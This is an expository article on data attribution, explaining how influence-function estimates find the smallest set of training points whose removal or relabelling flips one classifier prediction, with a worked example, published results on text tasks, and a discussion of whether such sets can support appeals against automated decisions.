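# How many training points must be removed or relabelled to change one prediction

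## The question and the influence-function estimate

A supervised learning model is trained on a set of examples, each pairing an input with a label. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs fit those labels. The trained model then handles new inputs without using the examples again. Data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's output back to the training examples behind it. Its basic method is to ask what the model would have output if some of the examples had been removed or relabelled before training.

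A binary classifier computes a probability for the input being examined, the *test point*, and compares it with a threshold, usually 0.5, to choose a class. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training points whose removal before training would have moved that probability across the threshold. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set whose labels would have to be changed to do the same.

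Removal deletes points from the training set. Relabelling keeps every input but switches the labels of some points to the other class. A *flipping set* is a set of training points whose removal or relabelling changes the prediction on the test point after retraining. The *removal number* is the size of the smallest flipping set under removal, and the *relabelling number* is the size of the smallest one under relabelling. The *retraining check* consists of retraining on the altered data to see whether the prediction changes.

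A small removal number marks a prediction as fragile, since a minor change in the training data would have reversed it. The set of removed points may also help someone contest a decision. Yang, Jain and Wallace imagine a student who gets a poor grade from an automated essay grader. If deleting a handful of training essays would have raised the grade, and those essays look mislabelled or irrelevant, the student has an argument. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) addresses nearly the same problem in economics, where the output is the estimated effect of a policy and the worry is that a few observations decide its sign.

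### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a training set has 100 points, 60 with the label 1 (positive) and 40 with the label 0 (negative). The model has a single parameter θ, and it outputs θ as the probability of the positive class for every input. Training picks the θ that minimises the average of ½(y − θ)² over the labels y. This θ is the mean label, 0.6. The model predicts "positive" when θ is at least 0.5.

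Deleting r positive points leaves a share of positives of (60 − r)/(100 − r). With r = 20 the share is 40/80, which is on the threshold. With r = 21 it falls to 39/79, about 0.494, and the prediction flips, so the removal number is 21. Relabelling r positive points keeps all 100 points and gives a share of (60 − r)/100. This first drops below one half at 49/100, when r = 11, so the relabelling number is 11. Relabelling needs fewer points because each change replaces a positive with a negative, while deletion only removes a positive.

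More than one set of points can attain the removal number. Here, removing any 21 of the 60 positive points flips the prediction, so there are roughly eight quadrillion smallest flipping sets. Real data seldom has this much symmetry, but Yang and colleagues warn that several distinct sets may each flip a prediction, which would complicate a dispute about any one of them.

### Why nobody can try every subset

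The arithmetic above works because all positive points are interchangeable. In a real training set, each point shifts the parameters in its own direction and by its own amount. Deleting every possible subset in turn, retraining, and checking the prediction quickly becomes impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) note in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points out of 100. At one microsecond per subset, a computer would need about 200 days to check them all. Choosing 11 points instead of 10 would raise that to about four and a half years.

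A computer testing a million subsets a second would need some 17 million years to confirm by brute force that no set of 20 points flips the prediction in the 100-point example, and that data set is far smaller than most in practical use. Tests that involve fitting a model usually take longer than a microsecond each. Broderick and colleagues assume one second per run and a data set of 400 observations. Checking every way of dropping just four of them would take more than a billion runs and over 33 years.

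### Deriving the influence function

The influence function puts a derivative in the place of retraining. It comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning models. The derivation is cleanest for a model that minimises a convex loss with a regulariser, the setting that Yang, Jain and Wallace also use:

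$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^{\top}\theta$$

Here $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ is a training point, $L$ measures how badly the parameters θ fit it, and the last term penalises large parameters with a strength λ. Under these conditions $R$ is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, $\hat\theta$. Training again on the same data always ends there, so the removal number depends on the data and not on randomness in training. The *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Because the bowl curves upward in every direction, $H$ has an inverse.

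The first step is to give one training point $z$ a small extra weight ε. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. Since $z$ already has weight 1/N in $R$, setting ε = −1/N removes it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every ε:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

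$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient is the point's push on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in their values. The same push moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

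Removal changes ε by −1/N, so a straight-line extrapolation puts the parameter change at $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. What matters for a flip, though, is the probability $f(x_t)$ that the model gives the test point $x_t$. The chain rule supplies it:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang applied the chain rule to the loss on the test point. Yang, Jain and Wallace applied it to the predicted probability, because the prediction changes only when that probability crosses the threshold.

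In the 100-point example, each quantity in the estimate is a single number. The Hessian is 1, the prediction changes one for one with θ, and a positive point has gradient 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Removing one positive point should therefore lower the prediction by 0.4/100 = 0.004. Retraining on the remaining 99 points gives 59/99, a drop of 0.00404, so the estimate for one point is off by one percent of the actual change.

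Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, shows what the formula measures in a less trivial model. If $p_i$ is the fitted probability for training point $i$ and $p_t$ the one for the test point, removing point $i$ has the estimated effect

$$\Delta f_i \approx -\frac{1}{N}\;p_t(1-p_t)\;(y_i - p_i)\;x_t^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

The factor $y_i - p_i$ is the error on the training point, so a point the model fits badly has more influence than one it fits well. The last factor measures how similar the training point is to the test point, adjusted for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Koh and Liang saw the effect of this adjustment in a classifier they trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. No pixel value is negative, so without the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$, every training image with the test image's label would count as helpful. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of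 those images turned out to be harmful.

All this takes much less computation than retraining. For a small model, a computer can invert the Hessian once and reuse the inverse for every training point. For larger models, Koh and Liang solve one linear system for the test point without forming the Hessian, and each training point then requires one inner product.

Relabelling needs only a small change to the formula. The altered objective subtracts the loss on the old label $y_i$ and adds the loss on the new label $y_i'$, so the difference of two gradients takes the place of one:

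$$\Delta f_i \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x_i,y_i',\hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_i,y_i,\hat\theta)\big]$$

To estimate the effect of changing a label from 1 to 0, Koh and Liang move weight gradually from the old version of the point to the new one and differentiate with respect to that weight, so the label change itself need not be infinitesimal. In logistic regression, this replaces the error $y_i - p_i$ with plus or minus one. A well-fitted point, which hardly matters under removal because its error is small, therefore counts in full under relabelling. In the example, the estimated effect per point rises from 0.004 for removal to 0.01 for relabelling.

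### From one point to a group

A flipping set usually has more than one member, and the standard estimate for a set S is the sum of the estimates for its points:

$$\Delta f(S) \approx \sum_{i\in S}\Delta f_i$$

This is *additivity*, the assumption that the effect of removing a set of points equals the sum of the effects of removing each point alone. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, point out that under additivity the best set of a given size is the points with the largest individual estimates. The search is then almost trivial, because one only has to sort the training points by their estimated effect in the wanted direction and add up the estimates from the top until the total moves the prediction past the threshold.

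Additivity also causes the estimate's error in the 100-point example. At 0.004 per point, 25 removals bring the estimated share to exactly 0.5 and the 26th takes it below. The estimate is therefore 26 removals, while the true answer is 21.

| Positive points removed | Share after retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 21 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
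| 25 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 26 | 0.459 | 0.496 |

Konrad and Kuschnig prove an exact formula for deletions from a one-variable regression, which explains the gap. For this model, the formula shows that removing r positive points lowers the share by 0.4r/(100 − r), whereas the influence estimate is 0.4r/100. The true denominator shrinks with each deletion because fewer points remain in the average. Each removal therefore increases the effect of the next, and a sum of separately computed effects leaves out that increase. The omission is 1% of the true change when r is 1 and 21% when r is 21.

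Relabelling keeps the denominator at 100, so each relabelled point lowers the share by 0.01. Eleven take it from 0.60 to 0.49, and the influence-function estimate is exact. Logistic regression keeps part of this advantage because its Hessian depends on the inputs and the fitted probabilities but not directly on the labels. Relabelling therefore changes the curvature only by changing the fitted parameters.

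Identical points are an easy test because it doesn't matter which ones are chosen, so only the count can be wrong. When the points differ, adding up their individual effects can also lead to the wrong choice of points, because some have little effect alone but a large effect together.

### How accurate the estimate proved to be

Koh and Liang checked the single-point estimate by retraining. They fitted logistic regression to 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the loss for that test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging and whose loss was not convex, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential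 images. The estimates were much too large for a linear support vector machine, because its loss consists of straight segments and carries almost no curvature information. The correlation reached 0.95 after Koh and Liang replaced the loss with a smoothed version.

None of this tested the estimate on groups of training points. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) did, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five data sets, including hospital readmissions, spam and images of dogs and fish. They built 1,700 groups per data set, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training points. To try to make the estimate fail, they formed many of the groups from points that shared a feature, sat in one cluster or strongly influenced the same test point. The estimates ranked the groups very well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but absolute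 errors could be large, and the estimate usually understated the real effect.

Their explanation starts from a more careful approximation, the Newton step. It multiplies the same summed gradients by the inverse of the Hessian after the removal, whereas the influence function uses the Hessian from before. Removing points from a convex loss reduces its curvature, so the parameters can move further than the old curvature implies. In the 100-point example, the loss is quadratic, so the Newton step is exact. Removing 21 points lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.79, and the true drop is 0.084/0.79 = 0.106.

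Koh and colleagues also showed that influence estimates do not always rank groups well or underestimate their effects. On synthetic data, they constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. The high correlations therefore depend on properties of their data sets that they could not fully identify.

If influence estimates are consistently too small, the search for a flipping set stops late and returns more points than necessary, but removing them still flips the prediction, as removing the 26 points does here. When the estimates rank points wrongly, the search selects the wrong points, and retraining can confirm that the resulting set flips the prediction without revealing that a much smaller set exists.

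In the later paper *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins measured this error by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points from logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings. The ordinary estimate typically underestimated the effect of removal. The error grew as the number of parameters approached or passed the number of training points, and it vanished under strong regularisation. They instead compute a separate Newton step for each point and add the steps up, which keeps the search easy, and on their data the sums closely matched the results of retraining. The method barely changes the 100-point example, where the estimate per point rises from 0.4/100 to 0.4/99 and the predicted removal number falls only from 26 to 25. Its guarantee relies on different points shifting the model in nearly unrelated directions, and here all the positive points shift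 it in the same direction.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, then derived how the errors scale for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. Here n is the number of training points, d is the number of features and k is the number of points removed, with k and d both well below √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error is about kd/n² when the removed set is random. The influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n². When d is much larger than k, this difference is larger than the Newton step's own error by a factor of about √(d/k).

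However, a search picks flipping sets for their effect, not at random. For the worst set, the Newton error is about (k² + kd)/n² and the difference is about (k² + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n². Once k is much larger than d, both are of order k²/n², and the Newton step no longer has a clear advantage. The Newton step therefore helps most when a prediction depends on a few points in a model with many features.

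All of these results depend on convexity. Deep networks are not convex, and in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) list non-convexity, random initialisation and training dynamics among the reasons why estimates and retraining disagree for deep networks.

### What a checked set proves

If deleting a set of training points and retraining flips the prediction, the size of that set is an *upper bound* on the removal number. The bound holds however crude the method that suggested the set, because retraining confirms the flip. In the 100-point example, the influence search returns 26 positive points and retraining without them gives 34/74, so the removal number is at most 26.

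One can tighten the bound by putting points back one at a time and retraining after each. The prediction stays flipped from 25 removals down to 21. With 20 removed, the share is back on the threshold and the prediction is positive again, so the upper bound is now 21. But this shows only that removing those particular 20 points fails. In a data set with varied points, removing a different 20, or a different five, might flip the prediction.

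A *lower bound* requires a proof that no set below a certain size can flip the prediction, including sets nobody has tried. Deleting any 20 points leaves at least 40 positives among the remaining 80, and deleting fewer cannot bring the share of positives below one half either. No set of 20 or fewer therefore flips the prediction, and since a set of 21 does, the removal number is exactly 21. The same argument applies to relabelling, since changing ten labels leaves at least 50 positives among the 100 points.

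The influence estimate of 26 did not prove that 25 points would be too few, and a search through the whole training set that finds no group that changes the prediction does not prove the prediction stable. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, make the same point about the method of Broderick and colleagues, which also sorts observations by influence. If removing the observations the method selects overturns a conclusion, that proves the conclusion unstable. But the method can never prove that a conclusion would survive the loss of a few observations, because removing a different group might overturn it.

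In the economics literature, Broderick and colleagues state the same guarantee by fixing how many observations can be removed and asking how far the result can move. Rerunning the analysis once without the proposed observations gives a lower bound on the largest possible movement. If that movement reverses the conclusion, the number of observations removed is an upper bound on the removal number.

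The gap between the two bounds varies widely across data sets. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) reports several published studies for which the bounds met, so the smallest set was known exactly. In another regression, with 3,895 observations and 211 dimensions, the search found that deleting about 3% of the sample would change the outcome, but none of the algorithms gave a useful lower bound.

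## Removing examples from text classifiers

Yang and colleagues built two search algorithms on the influence estimate and ran them on five text classification tasks. Each algorithm takes a trained model, its training set and one test point, and returns either a candidate flipping set or nothing. Neither retrains the model during the search, so a candidate is unconfirmed until it passes the retraining check.

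### Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2

Because the estimated effects of removing training points are additive, Algorithm 1 can use a simple search. It sorts the points by estimated effect and adds up the effects until the total crosses the threshold. The parameter shifts behind these estimates are the same for every test point, so the algorithm computes them only once. If the total never crosses the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing. Yang and colleagues learned during peer review that Broderick and colleagues had already proposed a similar procedure.

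Algorithm 2 begins with the same pass. If that pass yields a set, the algorithm updates the parameters to their estimated values without the set, recomputes the Hessian on the remaining training data, and re-estimates the influence of each point in the set. It then sorts those points again and looks for a shorter list that still crosses the threshold. A shorter list becomes the new candidate, and the process repeats until a pass brings no reduction. This took 2.3 passes on average across all the experiments. Because each pass considers only points in the current set, a training point left out of the first set cannot be added later, even if a smaller flipping set would have included it.

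Updating the parameter can make the influence estimates too large, although Yang and colleagues expected it to make them more accurate. In the 100-point example, the first pass returns 26 positive points, and the estimated share of positives without them is 0.496. Dropping those points from the Hessian lowers it from 1 to 0.74. At the new parameter value, each positive point has an error of 0.504 instead of 0.4, so its estimated effect rises from 0.004 to 0.504/74, or about 0.0068. At that rate, removing 15 points appears to be enough, and a third pass finds nothing smaller. But the removal number is 21. Retraining without 15 positives gives a share of 45/85, about 0.53, so the prediction stays positive. The new estimates are calculated for a data set that has already lost 26 points, so they are too large for one that has lost only 15.

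### Five tasks and two kinds of features

The training sets ranged from 6,920 movie reviews to 18,000 tweets, both labelled for positive or negative sentiment. A third task used 9,025 short texts expressing either joy or sadness. The essay task used 11,678 student essays, and Yang and colleagues labelled the top tenth of scores "A" and the rest "not A". The hate speech task used 9,632 forum posts, 11% of them hateful. Each task had about 900 to 1,300 test points.

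The model was always logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, for which influence estimates work well. Its inputs were either word counts or features from BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. BERT stayed fixed, so deleting a training text could change how the regression weighted the features but not the features themselves.

Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, except for hate speech. On that task, the model seldom gave a post a probability above 0.5, so they lowered the threshold to 0.25, the value that worked best on the training data.

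| Task and features | Set found | Confirmed flips, Algorithm 1 | Confirmed flips, Algorithm 2 | Mean set size, Algorithm 1 | Mean set size, Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essays, word counts | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Essays, BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotion, word counts | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
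| Emotion, BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

The two algorithms find sets for the same share of test points because they have the same first pass. Algorithm 2 then shrinks the sets by between about 30% and 70%, usually with fewer confirmed flips. On tweets with BERT features, the average set falls from 858 points to 569, while confirmed flips fall from 73% of test points to 68%. On emotion with BERT features, they fall by seven percentage points. The sets shrink with no loss of flips only for movie reviews and emotion with word counts.

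Yang and colleagues write that removing a set found by Algorithm 2 almost always flips the prediction. At least nine in ten sets do so with word counts, but about one in four fails with BERT features on tweets. When a set fails the retraining check, a user can retrain once more to test Algorithm 1's larger set, which the first pass of Algorithm 2 already produces.

The running times differ by much more than 2.3 passes would explain. With BERT features, Algorithm 1 took 8 seconds for all 1,000 test tweets and Algorithm 2 took 2,203. Algorithm 1 can reuse one Hessian for every test point, but Algorithm 2 needs new ones for each test point because removing each candidate set leaves different training data. Algorithm 2 still takes only about two seconds per prediction, much less than any search that retrains the model at every step.

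Yang and colleagues also compared influence with other ways of ranking training points for removal, including similarity to the test point, gradient similarity and random order. On movie reviews, they removed between 50 and 3,000 training points according to each ranking and retrained the model each time. Removing points by influence changed the predicted probabilities most.

### What the averages hide

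The average sizes cover only test points for which the search succeeded. With word counts, Algorithm 2 found sets averaging 134 essays for 12% of the essay test points, and 151 reviews for 78% of the movie test points. The similar averages therefore don't show that the two tasks are about equally fragile. If the 88% of essay predictions for which the search failed are harder to flip, as seems likely, a typical essay prediction has a much larger removal number than 134.

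The search can fail even when a flipping set exists. Deleting every "not A" essay from the training set, for example, would almost certainly make the model predict an A for any essay. The search misses such sets because the influence estimates add up to less than the true effect. Suppose the 100-point example had 90 positives and 10 negatives. The model would predict 0.9, each positive point would have an error of only 0.1, and removing one would have an estimated effect of 0.001. Removing all 90 would lower the estimate by 0.09, to 0.81, so Algorithm 1 would return nothing. But deleting 81 positives would leave 9 positives among 19 points and flip the prediction. In this simple model, the search fails whenever the larger class holds more than about 71% of the data.

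Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, suspected that the success rate for essays is low because 90% of them are "not A". They pointed out that Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold for the hate speech data, which is about as unbalanced, but left it at 0.5 for essays. Yang and colleagues had called the essay data more complex, but their essay model ranked a random A above a random other essay 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Separating the classes this well may itself contribute to the failures, since it puts many predictions far from the threshold.

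Su and colleagues also reran both algorithms on the five tasks with BERT features, using new random splits of the data for most of them. The median sizes they reported for the confirmed sets are far below the original means. For Algorithm 2, the median was 76 for movie reviews, compared with an original mean of 303, and 12 for essays, compared with 135. The new splits and possibly a different penalty on the parameters account for some of the gap. A few test points that needed very large sets would also raise the mean far above the median.

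In the rerun on tweets, the median set had 213 points with Algorithm 2 and 110 with Algorithm 1, even though Algorithm 2 cannot enlarge a set. The two medians describe different groups of tweets, because flips were confirmed for only 60% of test points with Algorithm 2 and 90% with Algorithm 1. A fair comparison of sizes would use only the test points on which both algorithms succeed.

The results were worse on new data. Su and colleagues tried ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements with three benign ones for every toxic one, using features from a newer language model. Both algorithms found sets for only 27% of test points, though nearly all of those sets passed the retraining check. On E-SNLI, which has about 549,000 sentence pairs and three classes, the algorithms proposed sets for 90% of test points, but fewer than one in 200 predictions flipped. The E-SNLI result is weak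 evidence about the two-class problem, because with three classes the prediction is the class with the highest probability, and crossing 0.5 need not change it.

### Set size and confidence

A classifier's predicted probability already indicates its confidence, so a removal count is useful only if it adds information. Yang and colleagues plotted the number of training points removed to change each prediction against the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. More confident predictions tended to require more removals, but many predictions with moderate or high confidence could be changed by removing a small number of points.

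The number of training reviews that must be removed to flip a prediction depends on how far its probability is from the threshold and how much each training review contributes to it. Two reviews may therefore both get a probability of 0.8 but need different numbers of removals. If one prediction depends on a rare word that appears in three training reviews, deleting those three may be enough to flip it. Many more deletions will be needed if the other depends on common words that hundreds of training reviews support.

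Some of the correlation comes from the search method. Logistic regression converts a score into a probability along a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. At probability p, the slope of this curve is p(1 − p). Both algorithms calculate this slope at the original prediction and use the same value all the way to the threshold.

For a prediction of 0.6, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is 0.24, so the linear estimate of the change in score needed to flip the prediction is 0.1/0.24, about 0.42. This is close to the true value of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. For a prediction of 0.95, the slope is 0.0475 and the estimate is 0.45/0.0475, about 9.5, which is more than three times the true value of ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9. For confident predictions, the search therefore tends to return sets that are larger than necessary, or no set at all. Estimating the effect on the score instead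 of the probability would remove this error.

The method overestimates how many training points must be removed, which strengthens Yang and colleagues' finding that confident predictions can have small sets. Whether small sets also predict mistakes is a separate question. Yang and colleagues say that small sets intuitively suggest fragility but that they did not formalise or evaluate the idea.

### One review, one essay

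Some predictions depended on a single training point. One test review praised a film that managed to "transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot". It was labelled positive, but the model predicted negative. Algorithm 2 identified one training review whose removal would have reversed the prediction. That review was negative and complained of "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews have little in common beyond a few striking words such as "sex" and "drugs".

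In the essay data, the model with BERT features similarly denied an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, although its score had earned one. Removing one training essay, which discussed the mood of a memoir and had scored below an A, would have changed the result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cyclist essay's author might reasonably argue that an essay on a memoir has no bearing on theirs, and that this is a reason to change the grade.

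An ordinary influence ranking would also have put these training points near the top. The search further shows that removing one of them is enough to change the prediction, and a person disputing the decision would rely on that fact.

In both examples, the data set's label shows that the model was wrong, so the complaint was justified before anyone looked at the training data. In a real dispute, the parties usually disagree about the correct answer. A correct prediction can also depend on one training point, and the person disadvantaged by that prediction could make the same argument about relevance. The memoir essay may be a good example of an essay that did not deserve an A. Its irrelevance to one cyclist essay does not show that the model would grade better without it.

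### Whether a flipping set can support an appeal

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the points the search finds have a large effect on a prediction but may be neither noisy nor wrong. Someone still has to judge each one. If a label is wrong, the natural remedy is to correct it instead of deleting the example, and correcting it may affect the prediction differently.

When several sets of training points flip the same prediction, an institution could choose which one to disclose. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine this problem for explanations based on changes to the person's own features, such as "with one more year of experience, you would have been hired". Many such statements can be true at once, and a decision maker may disclose only the harmless ones. They argue that a rejected applicant should be free to rely on any true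 statement of this kind, not just the one with the smallest change. If a candidate would have been hired with one more year of experience and also if he were white, race is the relevant ground for complaint, even if experience is the smaller change under a similarity measure.

The smallest set of training points whose removal flips a prediction is useful for measuring how fragile the prediction is, but it may not help someone appeal it. If the set is three sound examples, the person has nothing to dispute, whereas a set of twelve that includes eight wrong labels may give them a strong case. For an appeal, it would make more sense to search among doubtful training points and check whether removing only those flips the prediction. Neither algorithm does this, since both rank points by influence alone.

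Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions, with help from a case worker who knows the domain and the law. The limit protects privacy, because repeated queries can expose the model or sensitive information. Giving people access to training data threatens privacy more directly. In the essay example, the student would have to read other students' work. Su and colleagues note that explanations by example are impossible where the training data is private.

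Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence an appeal needs to start a review from the evidence it needs to overturn a decision. A small, confirmed flipping set with visibly wrong labels could plausibly start a review, but the size of the set alone is weak evidence for overturning the decision.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a more exact account of what would be sufficient. It considers decision makers who are committed to a rule, such as lending whenever the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's features, exceeds a threshold. An applicant can then appeal by showing, in one of three ways, that the decision probably breaks this rule. The first is to train many equally good models on the same data, varying choices such as random seeds and settings, and count their decisions on the case. If 70% of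 them approve the loan and 30% reject it, the chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is at least 30%. The other two are to prove that the lender holds incorrect information about the applicant, or to supply new information that the model did not consider.

A flipping set does not fit the first route. The 30% bound depends on drawing models at random, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend building the collection without regard to the applicant's features. The search for a flipping set instead chooses the altered training data for its effect on one person, so finding such an alteration is little evidence of how often equally good models would disagree. If a review finds that the removed examples had wrong labels, the appeal is based on those errors, because the retrained model uses better data than the original. The appeal would be just as strong with fifty wrong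 labels as with one.

European law allows such arguments but does not settle them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the article supports access to their three kinds of evidence, which do not include training examples.

Deleting a training point to change one person's prediction also changes the model for everyone else. Yang and colleagues studied each test point separately and did not measure these side effects. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) uses influence estimates to choose training data that improves accuracy across many test points, which is closer to what a model's owner would want from a correction.

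### Who would have a small set

Many people might not have a flipping set of a manageable size. Avksientieva (2025), in *REACT*, estimated how many of 31,655 training records one would have to remove to change a prediction from low income to high income. For about 11% of the people concerned, fewer than 100 removals appeared to be enough. Among those whose prediction could change without deleting the entire training set, the median was 24,723 records, or 78% of the data. These are rough estimates from an attribution method that avoids repeated retraining, and they may be well above the true numbers.

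Women needed more removals than men on average. This was also true in a second version of the model, which Avksientieva trained to reduce the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. An appeals process that relied on small flipping sets could therefore be harder for one group to use than for another. In a model of police strip searches in Toronto, predictions that a person would be searched took fewer removals to reverse than predictions that they would not. Avksientieva connects this to the higher error rate among predicted searches. This is modest evidence that predictions that take few removals to reverse may be wrong more often, although it compares two groups of predictions, not individual ones.

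Su and colleagues replace the classifier with one whose use of training data is easier to trace. It keeps the features from a neural network but labels each input by a vote among the five nearest training examples. To flip a prediction, their search deletes the nearest examples that carry the predicted label, one at a time, until the vote changes. The search requires no retraining and takes less than a second. It flipped every prediction on both data sets, with a median of 211 deletions on ToxiGen and 77.5 on E-SNLI. The replacement classifier's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original neural network's.

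Su and colleagues do not claim that their sets are the smallest possible, but with two classes they are. The prediction flips only if three of the five nearest examples carry the other label, so at most two examples with the predicted label can remain closer than the third-nearest example with the other label. The search stops as soon as this holds, and any smaller deletion would leave at least three of these closer examples. Any two of them can remain, so there are usually many smallest sets.

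This exactness applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier but not to the network that supplied its features, which learned from the full training set, including the deleted examples. The search does not update those features. Yang and colleagues make a similar simplification by keeping BERT fixed. Retraining the features could change the answer and, in networks, make it depend on the random seed. A median of 211 examples is also a lot to read, let alone dispute, and Su and colleagues did not test their explanations on users.

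There is little research on what users want. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) drew on interviews with 10 AI practitioners and a survey of 31, and found tasks that researchers in the field had largely overlooked. It warns that the field may keep producing methods without first finding out who needs them. Yurrita and co-authors interviewed 21 people with experience of renting out their homes about contesting decisions by public AI systems. The participants wanted help understanding a decision, support in challenging it, and a clear account of who was responsible. A flipping set might help people understand a decision, if someone explains why those examples mattered.

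## Relabelling examples instead of removing them

In the 100-point example, flipping the prediction takes 11 relabelled points or 21 removed ones. Yang, Xu and Yu tested whether relabelling also takes fewer points than removal on other data. They used four of the five text tasks from the removal study, leaving out the emotion task, and a table of 21,120 consumer loans, half of which ended in default. Their model was again logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters.

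### What a new label does to the objective

For a set S of relabelled points, swapping the old loss terms for the new ones changes the training objective to

$$R_S(\theta) = R(\theta) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\big[L(x_i,y_i',\theta) - L(x_i,y_i,\theta)\big]$$

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, swapped old loss terms for new ones to correct a trained model without retraining it. If nothing replaces the old terms, the swap is a deletion. The inverse Hessian and the chain rule convert the gradient of the resulting change in the loss into an estimated change in the test point's probability, as they do for removal.

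In logistic regression, the term in brackets is simple. A point with label 1 and fitted probability p has loss −ln p, which becomes −ln(1 − p) under the new label. The difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the model's score, θᵀx. Relabelling the point therefore adds its full feature vector x to the gradient, while removing it adds only (1 − p)x. Both changes push the parameters in the same direction, but relabelling pushes 1/(1 − p) times as hard.

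If the model gives a point's own label a probability of 0.95, the ratio is 20, and at 0.8 it is 5. At 0.05, which often means that the label is wrong, the ratio is 1.05 and relabelling has hardly any advantage over removal. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) derives the same ratio for the effect on test loss.

The score is linear in the parameters, so including it in the objective adds no curvature. The relabelling estimate is therefore exact for a set of any size in least squares, where the curvature is the same everywhere, but it still has errors in logistic regression because the curvature changes with the parameters.

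### Sets found and sets confirmed

The search uses Algorithm 1 with the new estimates and does not make a second pass to shrink the set. The table shows percentages of all test points and includes the confirmed flips from removing examples with Algorithm 1 for comparison.

| Task and features | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed | Removal: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 100% | 72% | 78% |
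| Movie reviews, BERT | 100% | 73% | 76% |
| Essays, word counts | 77% | 40% | 12% |
| Essays, BERT | 76% | 39% | 9% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 99% | 87% | 65% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 99% | 86% | 49% |
| Tweets, word counts | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| Tweets, BERT | 100% | 68% | 73% |
| Loans | 61% | 49% | not tested |

Relabelling does much better on essays and hate speech, where one class makes up about 90% of the data. On such data the removal search often runs out of points, as it did in the averaging model with 90 positives and 10 negatives. Relabelling 41 of those positives flips the prediction, and the estimate is also 41.

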